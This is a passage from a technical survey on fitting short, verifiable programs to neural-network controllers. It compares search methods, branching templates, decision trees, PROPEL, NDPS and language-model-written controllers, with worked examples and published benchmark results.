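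Results still depend on the random seed. Across 100 seeds, the method succeeded about 70% of the time on five of six simulated robots and only 20% of the time on the walker. Some humanoids learned to hop on one leg or walk backwards. Those searches maximized reward, whereas imitating a teacher's actions leaves less room for such oddities, but an engineer should still repeat the search with several seeds and compare the resulting programs on new rollouts. The method was still in use in 2026, when Ahmed and colleagues chose it for their robots.

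### Other ways to search

*Evolution strategies* also compare randomly nudged programs, but the version that Mania and colleagues discuss replaces the scores with ranks. The size of MAX then no longer matters, and no single failure can produce an enormous step. However, the search no longer follows the slope of the stated objective, so it is harder to tell what it optimizes. On four simulated robots, evolution strategies needed roughly 5 to 23 times as many simulation steps as augmented random search. But they trained neural networks, while augmented random search trained linear policies, so the comparison is weak evidence about the search rule alone. Evolution strategies work well in parallel, and trained a humanoid in about 10 minutes on 1,440 processors. Augmented random search took up to 21 minutes on 48 processors for half of its seeds.

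*Bayesian optimization* is designed to extract as much information as possible from each rollout. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the scores of all the programs tried so far. For any θ, the model predicts a score μ(θ), where lower is better, and an uncertainty σ(θ). A simple rule is to pick the next θ by minimizing μ(θ) − βσ(θ), where β sets how much the search favors unexplored regions.

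Bayesian optimization is worth the effort when only a few rollouts are practical, for example on a real machine. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, write that tens of experiments may be enough for a controller with few parameters. The computation grows with the cube of the number of programs tried, so the method makes little sense when a simulator can produce thousands of rollouts per minute. Its model of the scores also assumes that similar parameters have similar scores, which is false at the edge of the safe range, so a fixed penalty for failed runs has to be designed carefully. Stenger and colleagues describe an alternative that replaces the missing score of a failed run with a pessimistic prediction from the model.

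The vast majority of the 110 hardware studies reviewed tuned fewer than 10 parameters, but *BO-Arena* (2026) describes how Bayesian optimization has moved from problems with fewer than 20 parameters to some with more than 1,000. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, attribute part of that success to methods that search locally instead of exploring the whole space. Local search suits program fitting because least squares usually provides a reasonable starting point.

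*Exact gradients* are available if the simulator is differentiable, that is, if software can compute how each next state changes with the current state and the action. Applying the chain rule through the whole rollout then gives the slope for every parameter in θ at once, and takes about as much computation as a few ordinary rollouts. The calculation also needs the slope of the teacher's action with respect to the state, because changing θ changes the states in which the teacher acts.

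In the rollout from x = 1 at θ = 0, the exact slope of the score on the safe states is −45.2. Algorithm 1's estimate is −91.4, or −45.7 after halving, so the two methods nearly agree. With 1,330 parameters, the exact method would take far less computation. But it leaves out the penalty completely, for the reason Suh and colleagues give, so the engineer has to use a graded penalty instead.

Impacts and friction cause similar failures because they make the motion jump. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, fitted a 21-parameter linear policy that steers a paddle over 200 steps to hit a ball. Optimization with exact gradients stalled at the impacts, while methods that detected the jumps and switched to sampled estimates kept improving. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, where the motion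 is smooth, exact gradients did well and purely sampled estimates did worst.

On a one-legged hopper and a four-legged robot, combining exact and sampled slopes worked best, with more weight given to whichever estimate varied less. Onoda and colleagues conclude that noise in the slopes, rather than the jumps, is usually the main difficulty on such standard tasks. Slopes can also grow very rapidly along a rollout. In the example at θ = 0, a small change in θ moves the state by about the same amount after one step, 7 times that amount after two and over 200 times after three. Shorter rollouts limit this growth.

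| Method | Number of parameters | Effect of jumps in the objective | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Up to thousands | Cannot include them | One teacher query per fixed state |
| Algorithm 1 | Best with few | Can cause huge steps | Two batches of rollouts per iteration |
| Augmented random search | Up to thousands, but slower | Limited by scaling | Two batches per direction |
| Evolution strategies | Large networks | Limited by ranking | Very many rollouts, easy to run in parallel |
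| Bayesian optimization | Usually under 10 on hardware | Distort the model | Few rollouts, growing computation |
| Exact gradients | Any number | Invisible | Slopes of simulator and teacher |

For a short program and a fast simulator, it makes sense to fit by least squares first, then refine with augmented random search on full rollouts. Exact gradients are attractive for templates with hundreds of terms if the dynamics are smooth. If the parameters are whole numbers or the objective is very irregular, Zhu and colleagues point to a simpler random search that doesn't estimate a slope. It tries a random change and keeps it only if the score improves.

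### How long the search takes

On a desktop computer in 2019, Zhu and colleagues took between 41 and 1,217 seconds per benchmark to construct the complete safe program. That time can include several rounds of searching, failed proofs and new searches on smaller start sets. Training the teacher took a further 895 to 1,165 seconds.

The number of parameters explains only part of the variation in time. A car suspension with four state variables took 41 seconds. The stricter pendulum task has only two variables but took 1,107 seconds, because its program needed three formulas. The 18-variable Oscillator needed only one formula and took 618 seconds.

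The proof can also take up much of the total time. The line of eight cars took the longest, at 1,217 seconds, and in a separate set of runs the verifier needed 540 seconds for that system. For the self-driving car, the verifier needed 24 seconds, compared with a total of 185 seconds.

The search is most useful when the system changes after training. Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum heavier or longer, lengthened the pole on the cart, and put an obstacle in front of the car. They kept the old networks as teachers and found new safe programs in 239 to 581 seconds. The networks in this experiment were larger, and training one took at least 1,500 seconds.

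## Templates with branches

When a single formula fits poorly, guards let the program switch between several formulas, but the search then has to find the guards as well as the coefficients.

### Two branches on the example

The least-squares program u = −0.8x pushes harder than the teacher near zero and more weakly near the ends of [−1, 1]. A guard at |x| = 0.5 allows a different slope in each region:

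$$u = \begin{cases} \theta_1 x & \text{if } |x| \le 0.5 \\ \theta_2 x & \text{if } |x| > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

When the guard is fixed, fitting the branches is easy because least squares can fit each one on its own states. The fitted slopes are θ₁ = −0.575 and θ₂ = −0.832, and the mean squared error falls from 0.00571 to 0.00330. The program is safe, and it takes the state from x = 1 to 0.868, compared with 0.9 for the single line.

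The guard also introduces a discontinuity that the single line did not have. At x = 0.5, the program's action jumps by 0.129, from −0.288 to −0.416, while the teacher's action there is −0.3125 and changes smoothly.

Repeating the fit with other guards gives the lowest error near 0.75 rather than at 0.5. The error there drops to 0.00152, with slopes of −0.669 and −0.896. The jump grows to 0.170, so a closer fit on average does not make the program smoother.

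### Why guards are hard to fit

Moving a guard reassigns states from one branch to the other. Suppose the data consists of 21 states spaced 0.1 apart, and the slopes stay at −0.575 and −0.832. As the guard moves down past 0.5, the states at ±0.5 change branches, and the squared error at each jumps from 0.0006 to 0.0107. Moving the guard between 0.5 and 0.6 changes nothing. The objective is therefore a step function of the guard, and a search that nudges the guard in both directions finds either no difference in the objective or a large one, as with the penalty for unsafe states.

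Rollouts make this worse because the later states change too. From x = 0.5, the inner branch leads to 0.375 and the outer branch to 0.246, and the two rollouts remain different afterward.

If the guard tests one variable, an engineer can try every split, because 1,000 states allow only 999. If it tests a weighted sum of two variables, there are about 500,000 ways to split the same states, and with 18 variables there are around 10³⁸.

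The jumps disappear if the branches give the same output at the guard. In the example, this requires adding a constant to the outer branch. With the guard back at 0.5, the best such program has a slope of −0.559 up to the guard and −1.330 beyond it, mirrored for negative states. Its mean squared error is 0.00029, about a tenth of the error with the jump, although it has no more free parameters. In general, if the guard is w·x > b, the second formula has to equal the first plus a multiple of w·x − b. A ReLU, a common type of neural network unit, adds the same kind of term, so a program with many guards of this kind is a small neural network again.

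A smooth teacher like this one needs no guards, because the cubic template fits it exactly with two numbers. Guards are more useful when the teacher switches between behaviors or when no linear program is safe. The second case arose earlier, where the system can start anywhere in [−3, 3] and everything outside is unsafe. A program with θ = −3 for |x| ≤ 2.25 and θ = −5 beyond that is safe there. It takes x = 3 to 2.1 and keeps every other state in [−3, 3] inside the interval. However, the guard has to lie between about 2.22 and 2.45, so a small error in its position makes the program unsafe.

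### A search over whole programs

In their work on the race car, Verma and colleagues search for the guards, the formulas and the numbers together. They call the method Neurally Directed Program Search, or NDPS. Its sketch is a small grammar instead of one formula with blanks:

- A program is either a PID controller or an if-then-else statement with a program in each branch, so branches can be nested.
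- A guard tests whether a constant plus a weighted sum of the latest sensor readings is above zero. Guards can be joined with "and" and "or".

This grammar allows infinitely many templates, so the search stays close to a current program. The outer loop is the DAgger variant described earlier, which starts from the best driver in a pool of imitators and adds data from the current program's laps. Each round then looks for a better program in three steps:

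1. The search replaces the current program's constants with blanks, deletes some of its parts and regrows them by the rules of the grammar, trying shorter expressions first. This yields a set of similar templates.
2. Bayesian optimization fits the numbers in each template, and the program closest to the network on all the data becomes the candidate.
3. The candidate drives on the track. If it earns more reward than the current program, it takes over and the next round begins. Otherwise the search stops and keeps the current program.

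The starting pool also comes from listing templates and fitting their numbers. The search uses reward only to choose from this pool and in step 3. Otherwise it minimizes distance to the network, which is a simpler objective than the reward of a whole lap. The pool is necessary because the result depends heavily on the starting program, and the closest imitator is not always the best driver.

NDPS ends its search after a single round without improvement. Ahmed and colleagues found that when a language model repeatedly revised controllers for Atari games, a good revision was sometimes followed by a worse one, so they recommend keeping the best controller found at any point. NDPS also keeps its best program, but by stopping after one bad round it could miss a later improvement.

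### The acceleration program

For the harder of two tracks, NDPS found an acceleration program with one guard. Let r be the engine-speed reading, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let e = target − r. The program is

$$u_t = 3.97\,e_t + 0.01 \sum_{j=0}^{4} e_{t-j} + 48.79\,(r_{t-1} - r_t)$$

$$\text{target} = \begin{cases} 0.44 & \text{if } -0.001 < \text{TrackPos} < 0.001 \\ 0.40 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

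TrackPos is the car's offset from the middle of the track. The program sets a higher target engine speed when the car is almost exactly in the middle, and the two branches are otherwise identical. The teacher has three hidden layers of 600 units (Verma, 2019, *Verifiable and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning through Program Synthesis*), which means more than 700,000 weights if the layers are fully connected.

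Crossing the guard changes the acceleration command by 0.161. Verma and colleagues proved that if the engine-speed readings change by less than 0.006 in total over six steps, the command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. The jump at the guard accounts for about a third of that bound.

The guard is also narrow. Reasonable values of TrackPos run from −1 to 1, so the first branch covers a thousandth of that range. The program for the easier track has the same form, but its guard is ten times narrower.

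### The racing experiment

Verma and colleagues tested NDPS in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and removed one component at a time. Each search had 12 hours. Lap times are averages over a three-lap race. The reward is per time step and depends on the car's speed, angle and position.

| Controller | Easier track: lap time | Reward | Harder track: lap time | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher network | 54.27 s | 118.39 | 1:49.66 | 71.23 |
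| NDPS | 1:01.56 | 115.32 | 2:38.87 | 54.91 |
| NDPS without branches | 1:01.60 | 115.25 | 2:45.13 | 52.81 |
| No teacher | 2:07.09 | 58.72 | Timed out | – |
| No added data from program laps | Timed out | – | Timed out | – |
| No sketch | Timed out | – | Timed out | – |

The branches contributed the least. On the easier track they saved 0.04 seconds, which Verma and colleagues would treat as a tie. They allowed up to five nested if statements, but when two programs were within a second of each other, they preferred the one with fewer, because the starting position alone can cause a difference that large. On the harder track the branches saved about six seconds, or 4%. That is probably a real gain, but the comparison gives only one figure per setting, and two runs of the same search could also produce different programs.

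The other components determined whether the search found a usable program. Without the PID sketch, the search covered the entire policy language and never found a program that could finish a lap. Without the teacher, it found one only for the easier track, and that program took twice as long per lap.

The program was slower than the network it imitated, by 13% on the easier track and 45% on the harder one. But it steered more smoothly, with a standard deviation in its steering commands of 0.13 on the easier track, compared with 0.60 for the network. When the two sensors the program relies on each failed to report half the time, it drove 1,976 meters on the easier track before crashing, while the network drove 21 meters. The programs could also finish laps on new tracks where the networks crashed.

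### Fitting guards with a constraint solver

For teachers with only a few possible actions, Verma and colleagues also tried a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a list of logical conditions.

For example, their program for Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing its tip above a certain height, reads one of six sensors. It chooses action 2 if c plus the reading is negative, and action 0 otherwise. Each recorded state gives a condition on c. If the teacher chose action 2 at a reading of r, c has to be below −r, and if it chose action 0, c has to be at least −r. Usually no value of c meets every condition, so each condition has a weight and the solver looks for the c that satisfies the largest total weight. The published program has c = 0.1357.

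Verma and colleagues compared the two methods on three standard control tasks. Higher rewards are better.

| Task | Teacher network | Constraint solver | Bayesian optimization | Counts as solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −63.17 | −84.16 | −127.21 | No threshold |
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 197.53 | 183.15 | 143.21 | 195 |
| MountainCar (rock a weak car up a hill) | −84.73 | −108.06 | −143.86 | −110 |

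Bayesian optimization tended to get stuck at poor solutions. The solver did better on all three tasks and needed fewer recorded states, but only its MountainCar program reached the threshold for a solved task. The solver also scales badly to continuous actions, so Verma and colleagues did not use it for the race car.

### Growing a tree

Decision trees offer a faster way to find guards. The standard algorithm, CART, tries every threshold on every variable, keeps the split that reduces the error most, and repeats this on each side. This avoids searching over guards and formulas together, but because CART chooses one split at a time, it can miss two splits that only help in combination.

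Each guard in a CART tree tests a single variable, which is a poor match for many networks. Suppose the teacher acts differently depending on whether x₁ is larger than x₂, with both between 0 and 1. One test of the sign of x₁ − x₂ separates the two cases. A tree that splits the square into 25 columns and then tests x₂ in each column needs 49 tests and still gets 1% of the square wrong.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by giving CART the difference between every pair of variables as extra inputs. Their method, INTERPRETER, collects data with DAgger over ten rounds of 10,000 steps, limits the number of leaves, and prints the best tree as a Python program of nested if statements. Because the number of pairs grows quickly, they first remove variables that never change. In one Atari game,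 this reduces 172 variables (14,706 pairs) to 54 (1,431 pairs). Without this step, the computer ran out of memory on the largest games.

On Atari games, trees with single-variable tests never came close to the teacher, however many nodes they had. When the tests could use differences, programs of 64 nodes matched or beat the teacher on six of eight games. On simulated robots, the programs matched the teacher on a two-legged runner and a swimmer but could not control a walker or a one-legged hopper. One reason may be that each leaf of these trees outputs a constant action, which suits a game with a few buttons better than a motor. Kohler and colleagues also found that, on Pong, trees of the same size did equally well on average with or without VIPER's value weights.

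Tennis, another failure, shows how much a good guard can help. No tree of up to 64 nodes matched the teacher. Kohler and colleagues then split the game by hand, according to which side of the net the player was on, and fitted a 32-node tree to each side. The combined program did better than a single 64-node tree. The split compares two variables, so CART could have chosen it first, but a greedy algorithm tends to pass over a split that helps only after many further splits.

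For continuous actions, *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) puts a linear formula in each leaf and allows any weighted sum of variables in the guards. To find a guard, it draws a few recorded states at random and places a flat boundary through them. It then fits a separate least-squares formula on each side and scores the boundary by the combined error. The same calculation in the example gave 0.00330 for a guard at 0.5 and 0.00152 for one at 0.75. After trying many random boundaries, ORCAID refines the best one with an evolutionary search if its error is still too high. Finally, it merges neighboring regions that one formula can cover. For a MountainCar task with continuous actions, this reduced a tree of depth three to two rules that performed as well as the network.

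On nine control tasks, ORCAID's programs did at least as well as ordinary decision trees and were usually much smaller. The main drawback is that ORCAID is slower. For a simulated runner with 17 state variables and six actuators, it took about 30 minutes, compared with 15 seconds for an ordinary tree.

Trees are often still too large to read. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) simplifies them by trying one edit at a time, running the edited policy, and keeping the edit only if a statistical test indicates that the reward has not dropped by more than an acceptable amount.

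### Guards that come from proofs

In the method of Zhu and colleagues, each formula fitted after splitting the start states comes with its own invariant. The program uses that invariant as the formula's guard, so the method doesn't search for guards.

Their example is a Duffing oscillator, a damped spring that stiffens as it stretches, with position x and velocity y:

$$u = \begin{cases} 0.39x - 1.41y & \text{if } E_1(x, y) \le 0 \\ 0.88x - 2.34y & \text{otherwise, if } E_2(x, y) \le 0 \end{cases}$$

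E₁ and E₂ are the degree-4 polynomials from the two proofs. The two invariants together contain all the starting states, though neither does alone. The combined program is safe because the active formula never takes the state out of its own invariant. Once the state is in the first invariant, the program uses the first formula from then on, so it can switch from the second formula to the first but never back. A program with k branches built this way therefore switches at most k − 1 times in a rollout, whereas the race car's guard can switch at every step.

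These guards also avoid the staircase problem, because the search fits each formula without any guard. But they are hard to read. The three-branch pendulum program has 6 coefficients in its formulas and 39 in its guards. Its first two formulas are nearly the same, −17.28η − 10.09ω and −17.34η − 10.74ω, so the division between them reflects what the verifier could prove, and a reader can learn little from it about how the network behaves.

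The method can also miss safe programs because it requires each formula to keep the system safe on its own. In the example with starts in [−3, 3], the program with θ = −3 near zero and θ = −5 further out is safe only because it switches between them. With θ = −5 alone, the state goes from 3 to 2.1 and then to −3.35, which is unsafe. Any other θ that keeps the state safe on the first step from x = 3 also fails for almost all starts close to 3. So no set of separately proven linear formulas can cover the whole interval.

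### Templates learned from data

A search can also get its template from recorded behavior. In *What can we Learn Even From the Weakest?*, Medeiros, Aleixo and Lelis (2022) searched for programs to play two games. The first search imitated a player from the records of two or three matches, and a second search started from that imitation and tried to win. In the dice game Can't Stop, a player rolls repeatedly and must decide when to stop and secure the progress made so far. Even imitating a random player helped, although that player won only 2.8% of its matches against the intended opponent. A random player stops half the time, so the imitation had to include code that decides when to stop, and the second search only had to improve that code. In the strategy game MicroRTS, the best version of the method beat the winner of the 2020 competition on all four maps, while searches without imitation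 never won on the two larger maps.

The choice of distance was critical. Medeiros and colleagues first scored programs by the share of actions that matched the player's. This often failed, because good players of Can't Stop rarely stop, so a program that never stops still matches most of their actions. Comparing the positions at the end of the match worked better, because one decision to stop visibly changes the board. The same problem can affect any program with guards, since leaving out a branch that acts in 1% of states adds little to the average error, even if that branch prevents every crash.

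Other recent work searches for the structure using reward alone, without a teacher. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) nests two searches, an outer one over the arrangement of if statements and an inner one over the weights in their conditions. *DiPRL* (2026) also learns programs made of if statements, and notes that such programs may fall short on long tasks that need loops or memory.

The fastest method needs no search for a new teacher. In *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation of Neural A-Life Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Bulitko and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to read 64 input-action pairs and write a formula that computes the actions from the inputs. To make the training data, they generated 450,100 random formulas and computed each one's actions on random inputs. Training took about 28 hours on one graphics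 processor.

The teachers were small networks of 300 weights that control simulated animals on a grid. Each takes 11 numbers as input, such as the amount of grass in each direction, and chooses one of four moves or stays put. For 243 of these networks, the transformer took 0.63 seconds on average to write a formula, and its formulas matched the networks' actions more often than formulas from a genetic search that ran for 45 minutes. One formula picks the largest of four numbers: the grass to the left, above and to the right, and the animal's age. The animal moves in whichever of those three directions has the most grass until its age exceeds all three amounts, and then it moves down. This formula disagreed with its network on three of 512 test inputs. Choosing the largest of several numbers replaces several guards, so the formula needs no if statement.

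The result is less general than the speed suggests. Wang and colleagues kept only long-lived animals that made the choice with the best energy gain at least 75% of the time, and such behavior is easy to describe with a short formula about grass. They measured agreement on random inputs, which may differ from the states the animals actually visit. The language's only constants are multiples of 0.1 between 0 and 1, so a coefficient like the pendulum's −12.05 would require a long expression. For a physical system, an engineer could keep the form the transformer writes and refit the numbers by least squares or random search.

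## When the template cannot match the network

Even with extra terms and branches, a short program will rarely match a large network everywhere. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, use the term *representation gap* for a program's inability to represent its teacher's policy. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues distinguish this kind of error from those caused by an imperfect search or too little data. A better algorithm or more computation cannot reduce the representation gap, because it depends only on the teacher and the programs the sketch allows.

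All three kinds of error appear in the example. On states spread evenly over [−1, 1], the best program of the form u = θx has θ = −0.8 and a mean squared error of 0.0057. Stopping the search early, at θ = −0.77, adds 0.0003 to this error. Fitting to only two states, 0.5 and 1, gives θ = −0.925 and adds 0.0052. More search steps remove the first increase and more states remove the second, but the 0.0057 remains.

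If a template is linear in its parameters, least squares finds the best fit on a fixed set of states, so any error that remains on a large set comes from the template's inability to match the network. If the template has guards, no practical search is certain to find the best program, so it's hard to tell whether the error comes from the template or the search.

The gap also depends on the range of states. On [−0.2, 0.2], the best linear program is typically off by 0.0006, compared with 0.076 on [−1, 1]. An engineer who measures the gap only in normal operation can therefore miss it.

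A program can also lack information that the network uses. Suppose the teacher for the pendulum is −12.05η − 5.87ω, but the program reads only the angle η. At η = 0, the teacher's action is −0.587 when ω is 0.1 and +0.587 when ω is −0.1. The program has to give the same action in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 0.587 in one of them. *RAIL* (2026) studies teachers that use information their imitators lack, and finds that such errors can lead the imitator into unfamiliar states from which it doesn't recover.

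An engineer can accept a gap between the program and the network if the program is still safe and performs well enough. Otherwise, the engineer can enlarge the template, change the teacher, or fit the program to reward without a teacher.

### Enlarging the template

The errors of the best fit often show what the template is missing. In the example, the program's action minus the teacher's is −0.3x + 0.5x³. For positive x, this difference falls to about −0.09, returns to zero near x = 0.77 and reaches 0.2 at x = 1. This shape suggests a cubic term, and adding one eliminates the error. If the errors instead vary widely among states with nearly the same readings, adding more powers of those readings won't help, and the template probably needs another variable.

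But with enough extra terms and guards, the program loses the advantages it was supposed to have over the network.

### Changing the teacher

A network trained only for reward has no reason to stay close to what a short program can do. Another policy might perform almost as well and be much easier to imitate. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, look for such a policy by improving the teacher and the program in turn. Their method, PROPEL, works as follows:

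1. Start with a simple program, or fit one to a trained network.
2. Add a small network f to the program P, which gives the mixed policy h(s) = P(s) + λf(s). Keep P fixed and train f by reinforcement learning. A small λ keeps the mixed policy close to the program.
3. Use the mixed policy as the teacher and fit a new program to it with DAgger.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new program and a fresh network.

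Reinforcement learning methods for continuous actions usually follow the gradient of the reward with respect to the policy's parameters, but this gradient may not exist for a program with guards. PROPEL avoids this problem by using gradients only to update the network and fitting the program by imitation. Verma and colleagues call step 3 a *projection* because it replaces the mixed policy with the nearest program. They also save simulation time by keeping the states from earlier rounds and querying the new mixed policy on them.

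For a simplified version, suppose the task in the example is again to keep the sum of x² over a rollout small. Starting from x = 1, the sum is 1.96 for the original teacher and 2.64 for its closest linear imitation, θ = −0.8. The action −1.2x − 0.5x³ would bring any state to zero in one step. If step 2 moves the program's action halfway toward it, the first mixed policy is −x − 0.25x³. On an even grid over [−1, 1], the best linear fit to x³ is 0.6x, so the new program has θ = −1 − 0.25 × 0.6 = −1.15.

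| Round | θ | Cost from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.8 | 2.64 |
| 1 | −1.15 | 1.31 |
| 2 | −1.325 | 1.14 |
| 3 | −1.4125 | 1.09 |

With further rounds, θ approaches −1.5, where the cost is 1.04. The program does better than the original teacher after a single round, even though its template never changes. The mixed policies are also easier to imitate because they contain half as much of the cubic term as the original teacher, so the smallest possible squared error falls to a quarter, from 0.0057 to 0.0014.

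But the program no longer imitates the original teacher well. With θ = −1.5, its mean squared difference from that teacher is 0.169, about 30 times that of the least-squares fit. PROPEL is therefore unsuitable if the program has to explain or back up one particular network.

### What the convergence result guarantees

Verma and colleagues prove a bound on how much the programs from T rounds cost, on average, compared with the best program the sketch allows. The expected excess is at most proportional to

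$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{T} + \varepsilon} + \beta$$

Here σ measures the noise in the estimated slopes, β their systematic error, and ε the projection error. More rounds shrink only the 1/T term. The other errors remain, but they don't build up across rounds. The comparison is with the best program, so a network may still perform better.

The proof assumes that the cost is *convex* in the policy, which means that a policy that averages the actions of two others has a cost no higher than the average of their costs. Many control tasks violate this assumption. If one policy steers a car to the left of an obstacle and another steers it to the right, averaging their actions steers the car into the obstacle.

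The set of programs must be convex too. A linear template meets this condition because the average of two lines is a line, but programs with one guard do not, because averaging two of them can produce a program with two guards. Verma and colleagues point out that choosing randomly between programs would restore convexity, but the controller would no longer be deterministic. In the worst case, the noise σ can also grow exponentially with rollout length. The theorem makes the method plausible, but experiments are needed to establish that it works on a race car.

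### PROPEL on the race track

Verma and colleagues compared PROPEL with NDPS, the earlier method that imitates a fixed network, on five tracks in the TORCS simulator. They trained the networks with DDPG, a reinforcement learning method for continuous actions, and repeated each experiment with 25 random seeds. The table gives the median lap time in seconds and, in parentheses, the share of seeds that ended in a crash.

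| Track | Network | NDPS | PROPEL, started from a simple controller | PROPEL, started from the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 78.8 (24%) | 108.3 (24%) | 93.7 (4%) | 97.8 (12%) |
| E-Road | 89.7 (28%) | 126.8 (28%) | 119.2 (4%) | 108.1 (8%) |
| Aalborg | 101.1 (40%) | 163.3 (40%) | 147.3 (12%) | 140.5 (48%) |
| Ruudskogen | Crashed (68%) | Crashed (68%) | 124.6 (16%) | Crashed (68%) |
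| Alpine-2 | Crashed (92%) | Crashed (92%) | 256.6 (16%) | Crashed (92%) |

NDPS crashed exactly as often as the networks it imitated. PROPEL usually finished all five tracks, but only when it started from a simple hand-written PID controller. That controller never crashed but was very slow, taking 313 seconds on G-Track. When PROPEL started from a network instead, it failed on the two hardest tracks as often as the network did. Its success on those tracks therefore came mostly from starting with a safe controller.

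The last column is the fairer comparison with NDPS, because both methods begin with a trained network. On the three easier tracks, PROPEL's laps were 10 to 15% faster than NDPS's, which is good evidence that changing the teacher helps. One acceleration program that PROPEL found has the same form as the one from NDPS, so at least in this case, PROPEL did not need a larger template.

On a task where a pendulum has to swing up and stay upright, the network scored −133, NDPS −436 and PROPEL −188, so PROPEL's shortfall from the network was about 80% smaller than NDPS's.

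Verma and colleagues also tested each controller on the four tracks it had not trained on. In the median run, PROPEL's programs finished in 10 of the 20 combinations of training track and new track, and the networks in only two. Rajabpour and colleagues suggest that the programs did better because they drive more slowly. They halved the reward for forward speed and trained new networks on two tracks. Only 13 of 30 networks learned the easier track, and 4 of 15 learned the harder one. About 70 to 75% of the 13 could also finish each of two new tracks, and all 4 networks that learned the harder track finished both of their new tracks. The original, faster networks had crashed on all four new tracks. Much of the programs' advantage may therefore come from cautious driving rather than from being short.

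Rajabpour and colleagues also describe an earlier system that adapts its teacher to the student. The student is a small state machine that learns to get a car out of a tight parking space by switching between fixed commands, such as "forward and left", when a distance crosses a threshold. The teacher is an optimizer that searches for good action sequences, with a penalty for departing from what the current state machine would do. This keeps the teacher from finding maneuvers that the state machine couldn't carry out.

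### Learning from reward alone

If the program doesn't have to resemble a network, it could be trained directly on reward instead of imitating one. The main evidence against this approach comes from the pendulum with actions limited to between −1 and 1. Zhu and colleagues could not train a linear program directly on that task, though they could fit one to a network. They attribute the failure to overfitting.

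The example suggests another reason reward can be hard to use. The program u = θx keeps [−1, 1] invariant and its actions between −1 and 1 only when θ is between −1 and −0.7. A reward that records only whether a long rollout met both requirements is the same for θ = 0.1 and θ = −0.1, so a search that starts at θ = 0 cannot use it to choose a direction.

A graded reward gives the search a direction, but its terms must be weighted correctly. Suppose the penalty is the square of the next state plus w times the square of the action, averaged over [−1, 1]. The best program then has θ = −1.5/(1 + w), which is in the required range only if w is between 0.5 and about 1.14. With a smaller w the program breaks the action limit, and with a larger w it is unsafe. Imitating the teacher gives θ = −0.8 with no weight to tune. Training the teacher also required choosing a reward, but networks seem to be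 easier than programs to train from one.

In Verma and colleagues' race car experiments, too, the search without a teacher succeeded only on the easier track. But both experiments used search methods from 2018 and 2019, and later methods do better.

Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, learn both the structure and the numbers of a program from reward. They replace each hard guard with a gradual one. If B is the quantity that the guard tests, the action is

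$$\sigma(B)\,C_1 + (1 - \sigma(B))\,C_2$$

C₁ and C₂ are the formulas in the two branches, and σ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at B = 0. In the two-branch program from the previous section, the action jumps from −0.288 to −0.416 at x = 0.5. With a gradual guard, it passes smoothly through −0.352. Small changes in the guard then cause small changes in the action, so reinforcement learning can adjust the numbers in the guard like any others in the program.

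Qiu and Zhu train the program's structure as well as its numbers. At each point where the grammar allows several expressions, the policy uses a weighted average of all of them. Training alternates between updating the numbers and updating these weights. When it ends, they keep the expression with the largest weight at each point and retrain the numbers. The computation can grow exponentially with the program's depth, so the method suits only shallow programs.

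One of their programs guides a simulated four-legged robot through a maze to one of three goals. It has three branches, and the first combines 95% of a skill for moving up with 5% of a skill for moving left. A person can follow this logic, but each skill is a neural network, so verifying the whole controller would still mean verifying networks. Programs that contain only formulas still use σ, which is not a polynomial, so the engineer would have to approximate it or return to hard guards before using sum-of-squares tools.

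### Programs written by language models

Recent work uses language models to supply the structure. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed and colleagues had a language model write lists of features for simulated robots, then used augmented random search to fit the features' weights to the reward. They gave the model some records of each robot's random movements, but neither the equations of motion nor a demonstration. Each list has 14 features, so a two-legged runner with six actuators has 84 weights to fit. The team tried six lists per robot and kept the best controller.

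On nine of ten tasks, the controllers outscored two methods in which a language model writes a model of the robot for a planner. On six tasks, they even outscored a planner that had the true simulator. The table shows five of the robots.

| Robot | Controller's score | Planner with true simulator | Distance moved in up to 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | 3,959 | 893 | 212.6 m |
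| Swimmer | 321 | 318 | 12.8 m |
| Two-legged walker | 1,389 | 335 | 3.1 m |
| One-legged hopper | 1,155 | 229 | 1.5 m |
| Humanoid | 473 | 1,861 | −0.4 m |

The runner and the swimmer earn reward only by moving forward, so their scores reflect progress. The other three robots barely moved, but they also earn reward for every step they stay upright. The experiments also include no network trained by trial and error on the same robots, so they don't show how much worse the programs perform than such a network.

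A representation gap can also appear when the environment changes. In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues changed the physics of the game Flappy Bird, kept each program's code and refitted only its constants. This restored full survival in three of the five cases where a program had failed. But when they reversed gravity, no constants were good enough, because the game now required different code.

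In *Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026), a language model revises a whole program, including its numbers. It starts from a weak program, tries up to 30 revisions in a session, and keeps the best one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best language model's programs averaged 0.728 over 27 tasks in the standard setup, compared with 0.204 for the initial programs and 0.656 for networks trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method.

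About three quarters of the lead over PPO comes from the 11 tasks with discrete actions, where the programs scored 0.864 and PPO 0.733. On the 16 tasks with continuous actions, which are closer to the control of physical systems, the programs scored 0.633 and PPO 0.603. That lead is too small to mean much, because Zheng and colleagues trained PPO with a single random seed and for at most a million steps per task. The programs also took longer to develop, at 23 hours compared with 5.

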